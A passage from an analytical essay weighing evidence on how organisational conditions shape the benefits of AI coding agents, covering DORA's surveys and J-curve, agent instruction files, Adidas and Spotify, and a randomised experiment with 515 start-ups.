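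Even the real links may not be causal, because the same person rates the AI tools, the company's practices and the results at the same time. A respondent in a good mood may rate everything highly, although this alone would not make AI look more useful at well-run companies than at others. Good results can also change the other answers, which is a more serious problem. A developer whose agent works well may trust it more, which raises her adoption score, and may also describe her company as more supportive of AI.

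A profitable company might also hire better engineers, buy better models and build a better platform. DORA tries to adjust for such differences, but can adjust only for those it measured. It says in a footnote that it now prefers to speak of comparisons rather than effects, to avoid giving false assurance about causes. However, its executive summary still uses causal language, describing the seven practices as "proven to amplify" AI's benefits.

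Some records of actual work show a similar spread between teams. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* reports that the 59% rise in average activity on CircleCI's platform came overwhelmingly from the top 5% of teams. This would be expected if AI were an amplifier, but those teams may have adopted agents earlier or grown faster. Ranking teams by activity also tends to put any team that had an exceptional year near the top, whatever the reason.

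### The J-curve

DORA's guide *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts that most organisations will go through a J-curve, in which productivity first dips and then rises above its starting level. It attributes the dip to the time developers spend learning the tools, the additional generated code they have to check, and the need to adapt testing and approval to a larger number of changes.

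The curve in DORA's guide is a drawing with no numbers on either axis. The guide describes the depth and length of the dip as unpredictable and dependent on a company's technical maturity, its culture and the state of its platform. DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026), a podcast episode about the guide, describes a dip of one to three months.

The return depends heavily on how long the initial dip in output lasts. Suppose the furniture company finishes ten features a month. If output falls by 10% for three months and then settles at 10% above the old level, the company loses three features and makes them up by the end of month six. If the dip lasts nine months, it loses nine features and breaks even after a year and a half. Neither case includes the cost of the tools.

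DORA warns that managers often mistake the dip for failure and cancel the project. They could also make the opposite mistake and keep funding a failed project because they expect it to recover. A manager can guard against both mistakes by deciding beforehand how large a dip she will accept and when she expects it to end.

To test the J-curve, researchers have to follow the same firms through adoption, which DORA's surveys don't do. Chen and Stratton's study does, and its averages show more code and no fall in finished work after firms adopted agents, though such averages could hide an early dip and recovery. Chen and Stratton also found longer reviews, which fit the guide's second reason for the dip. In open-source projects that adopted Cursor, He and colleagues found almost the reverse of a J, with a burst of output that faded within two months. DORA's change from lower throughput in 2024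 to higher throughput in 2025 fits a J-curve, but different people answered different questions each year.

### Written instructions for agents

A company can change some conditions quickly and cheaply. For example, it can store written instructions for AI tools alongside the code, such as coding standards, rules about which files an agent may edit and a description of the system's design. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues linked this practice to a smaller rise in complexity after agents are introduced.

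They sorted projects into four levels. Level 1 has no AI files. Level 2 has background information such as rules and coding standards, level 3 adds reusable commands or agents with set roles, and level 4 has instructions for coordinating several agents. They developed the scale using 441 private codebases from 27 companies. Two-thirds of these were at level 1, and none had reached level 4. Nearly three-quarters of the AI files they could date had not changed since the first save.

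The researchers then applied the scale to the open-source projects from Agarwal and colleagues' earlier study. The table covers the projects whose first AI tool was an agent.

| Change after adopting agents | No AI files | Some AI files |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

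Projects with AI files added more code but had smaller increases in complexity and warnings. The difference between the groups is much less certain than the increases themselves, though. The study estimates changes on a logarithmic scale, where the effects on complexity are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If the two estimates are independent, then

difference = 0.423 − 0.236 = 0.187

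standard error of the difference = √(0.118² + 0.077²) ≈ 0.141

The difference is 1.3 times its standard error, and one at least this large would occur by chance almost one time in five if the files had no effect. For warnings, the difference is about 0.8 times its standard error. Neither result is strong, though the true uncertainty may be a little smaller because the groups share some comparison projects.

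Timing is another weakness. Among the projects in the table that had AI files, only 3.8% added the first one before the month they adopted the agent. The rest wrote their instructions that month or later. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that some may have written them because quality was already falling, in which case the study would understate the benefit. But teams that were already careful may also have been more likely to write instructions, in which case the study would overstate it.

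The groups differed in other ways too. Across all the projects, including those with earlier AI tools, the median project with AI files had 174 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, compared with 55 for those without. It also had more than four times as many pull requests. Teams with AI files may also have used better models, but the researchers couldn't see which models teams used. They present the results as a hypothesis for others to test.

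The advice to write a few pages of instructions is still reasonable, because doing so takes perhaps a day's work and the possible benefit is large. The benefit of more elaborate set-ups is less clear. In the full sample, complexity did not rise significantly at levels 3 and 4, but these levels had only 23 and 40 projects. Duplicated lines rose by 31.4% at level 4, possibly because those projects used agents most heavily.

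### Old code and tightly connected systems

Changing an old codebase is harder than writing instructions, and an old codebase may reduce what a company gains from AI tools. The foreword to DORA's 2025 report gives an example from Adidas, which has nearly a thousand developers. In a pilot of generative AI, teams that could test and release their part of the software independently gained 20–30% in commits, pull requests and feature delivery speed. Teams that were closely tied to the company's central business systems and waited longer for test results gained little or nothing.

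For example, if a developer at the furniture company changes the invoice page in a system with separate parts, the agent can run the invoice tests in two minutes and correct its own mistakes. If invoices, stock and accounts all depend on each other, she may need a four-hour test run and the agreement of two other teams. The agent writes the code just as quickly in both systems, but it can test it far less often in the second.

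However, Adidas did not assign teams to systems at random. Developers who work on central business systems may also use less familiar programming languages, follow stricter rules and do riskier tasks. The foreword does not give the number of teams. It also includes no comparison with teams that had no AI, so the gains could partly reflect other changes during the pilot.

A system's age also doesn't determine its structure, since an old system can have clean, separate parts and a two-year-old one can be tangled. METR's two trials don't settle whether age matters, since the smaller and younger projects in the follow-up showed no larger saving. The projects in the study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had a median age of under two years, so it provides little evidence about old code.

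On the podcast DevOps Paradox, Viktor Farcic argues that agents make bad codebases worse because they copy what they find, so an agent that reads unreliable tests will write more of them. His argument is plausible, since agents usually read the surrounding code before adding to it, but it is not a measurement. Researchers could test it by preparing a tangled and a tidy version of the same program and giving developers the same tasks in each, with and without an agent. If the agent saved much more time in the tidy version, the structure of the code would be the likely cause.

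### Spotify after its code changes doubled

Spotify already had many of the recommended practices before agents arrived. Its codebase was once growing seven times faster than its number of engineers, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. The company responded with a system that makes routine updates across thousands of software components at once. It has merged more than 2.5 million of these maintenance changes, most with no person involved.

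InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merges each month. Agents now also handle more complicated updates, such as helping the company move its backend services to a newer version of Java in three days.

Spotify's head of technology, Singer, reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that an automated update this year passed every check but still failed in production, affecting users. In response, Spotify strengthened its checks and increased its ability to undo changes. It also began scheduling automated changes during the working hours of the team that owns the software, so that someone who understands it is available if it breaks.

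Small faults can build up in a mobile app even when each release looks healthy. Suppose every release makes the app 0.5% slower to open, and the checks block only releases that slow it by more than 1%. After 20 releases the app is about 10% slower, although each one passed. A company that doubles its release rate reaches that point in half the time. To catch the slowdown, it has to compare each release with a fixed standard or a version from several months ago, as well as with the previous release.

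Some failures at Spotify had nothing to do with AI-written code. In June, video podcast episodes that normally appeared within minutes were delayed for hours. Singer blames ordinary mistakes, including a scheduling bug, too little spare capacity and missing alerts. He also says demand for AI has made computing power scarcer across the industry, so Spotify has less in reserve when one of its regions fails. Comparing a company's incident counts before and after it adopts AI tools would not separate these causes from faults in AI-written code.

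Singer argues that AI-assisted code isn't inherently worse, but that the systems for checking quality have to keep up with the pace. This is consistent with the evidence that total failures can rise even when the failure rate per change does not. However, Singer has an interest in this explanation, and he gives no failure rates from before and after the doubling. Gergely, an outside critic, writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that he stopped publishing video podcasts on Spotify because he thought reliability had become a low priority across much of the company.

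Good automation and frequent releases did not prevent new kinds of failure at Spotify. The company's experience can't show whether its new controls work. It changed its tests, scheduling and spare capacity in the same period, so even a clear drop in incidents would not show which change had helped.

### An experiment with 515 start-ups

None of the evidence so far comes from randomly assigning an organisational condition to some companies and not others. Clear policies, small batches, agent instructions, independent systems and better rollback each accompany better results in some settings, or seem sensible to the people who introduced them. However, a randomised experiment has tested one condition, knowledge of how other firms have reorganised their work around AI.

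*Mapping AI into Production*, a March 2026 working paper by Kim, Kim and Koning, reports a randomised experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups around the world. All the firms got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had rebuilt their workflows, teams and business models around AI, while the other firms attended workshops on general business skills. Both groups therefore had the same tools and technical training but differed in what they had learned about where to use them.

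*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that the firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, particularly in strategy and product development. They also completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group, and they sought 39.5% less outside investment.

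The firms that saw the cases were chosen at random, so the lesson probably caused much of the difference. It is less clear which part of the lesson mattered. The firms may have gained by reorganising their work, as the researchers believe, but the cases could also have given them better product ideas or more ambition. A further experiment could separate these explanations by giving some firms the product ideas without the examples of reorganisation.

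The revenue figure should also be read with care, because the gains were concentrated among the most successful firms. Suppose 100 firms in one group each earn $10,000, while in the other group 90 earn $10,000 and ten earn $100,000. The second group's average is $19,000, 1.9 times as high, even though the typical firm earns the same in both. Start-ups in a ten-week programme often begin with little or no revenue, so a few early customers can make a large difference. One firm in the study went from nothing to $40,000 with four customers.

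The experiment shows that firms with the same AI tools and technical training can get different results depending on what they know about using them. This supports a narrower version of DORA's claim that buying the tools is not enough, though the experiment did not test any of the seven conditions on DORA's list. For a company with an established product, the evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not measure how quickly or reliably the firms released software, and a new firm can redesign its work without moving hundreds of people or replacing a 20-year-old accounting system.
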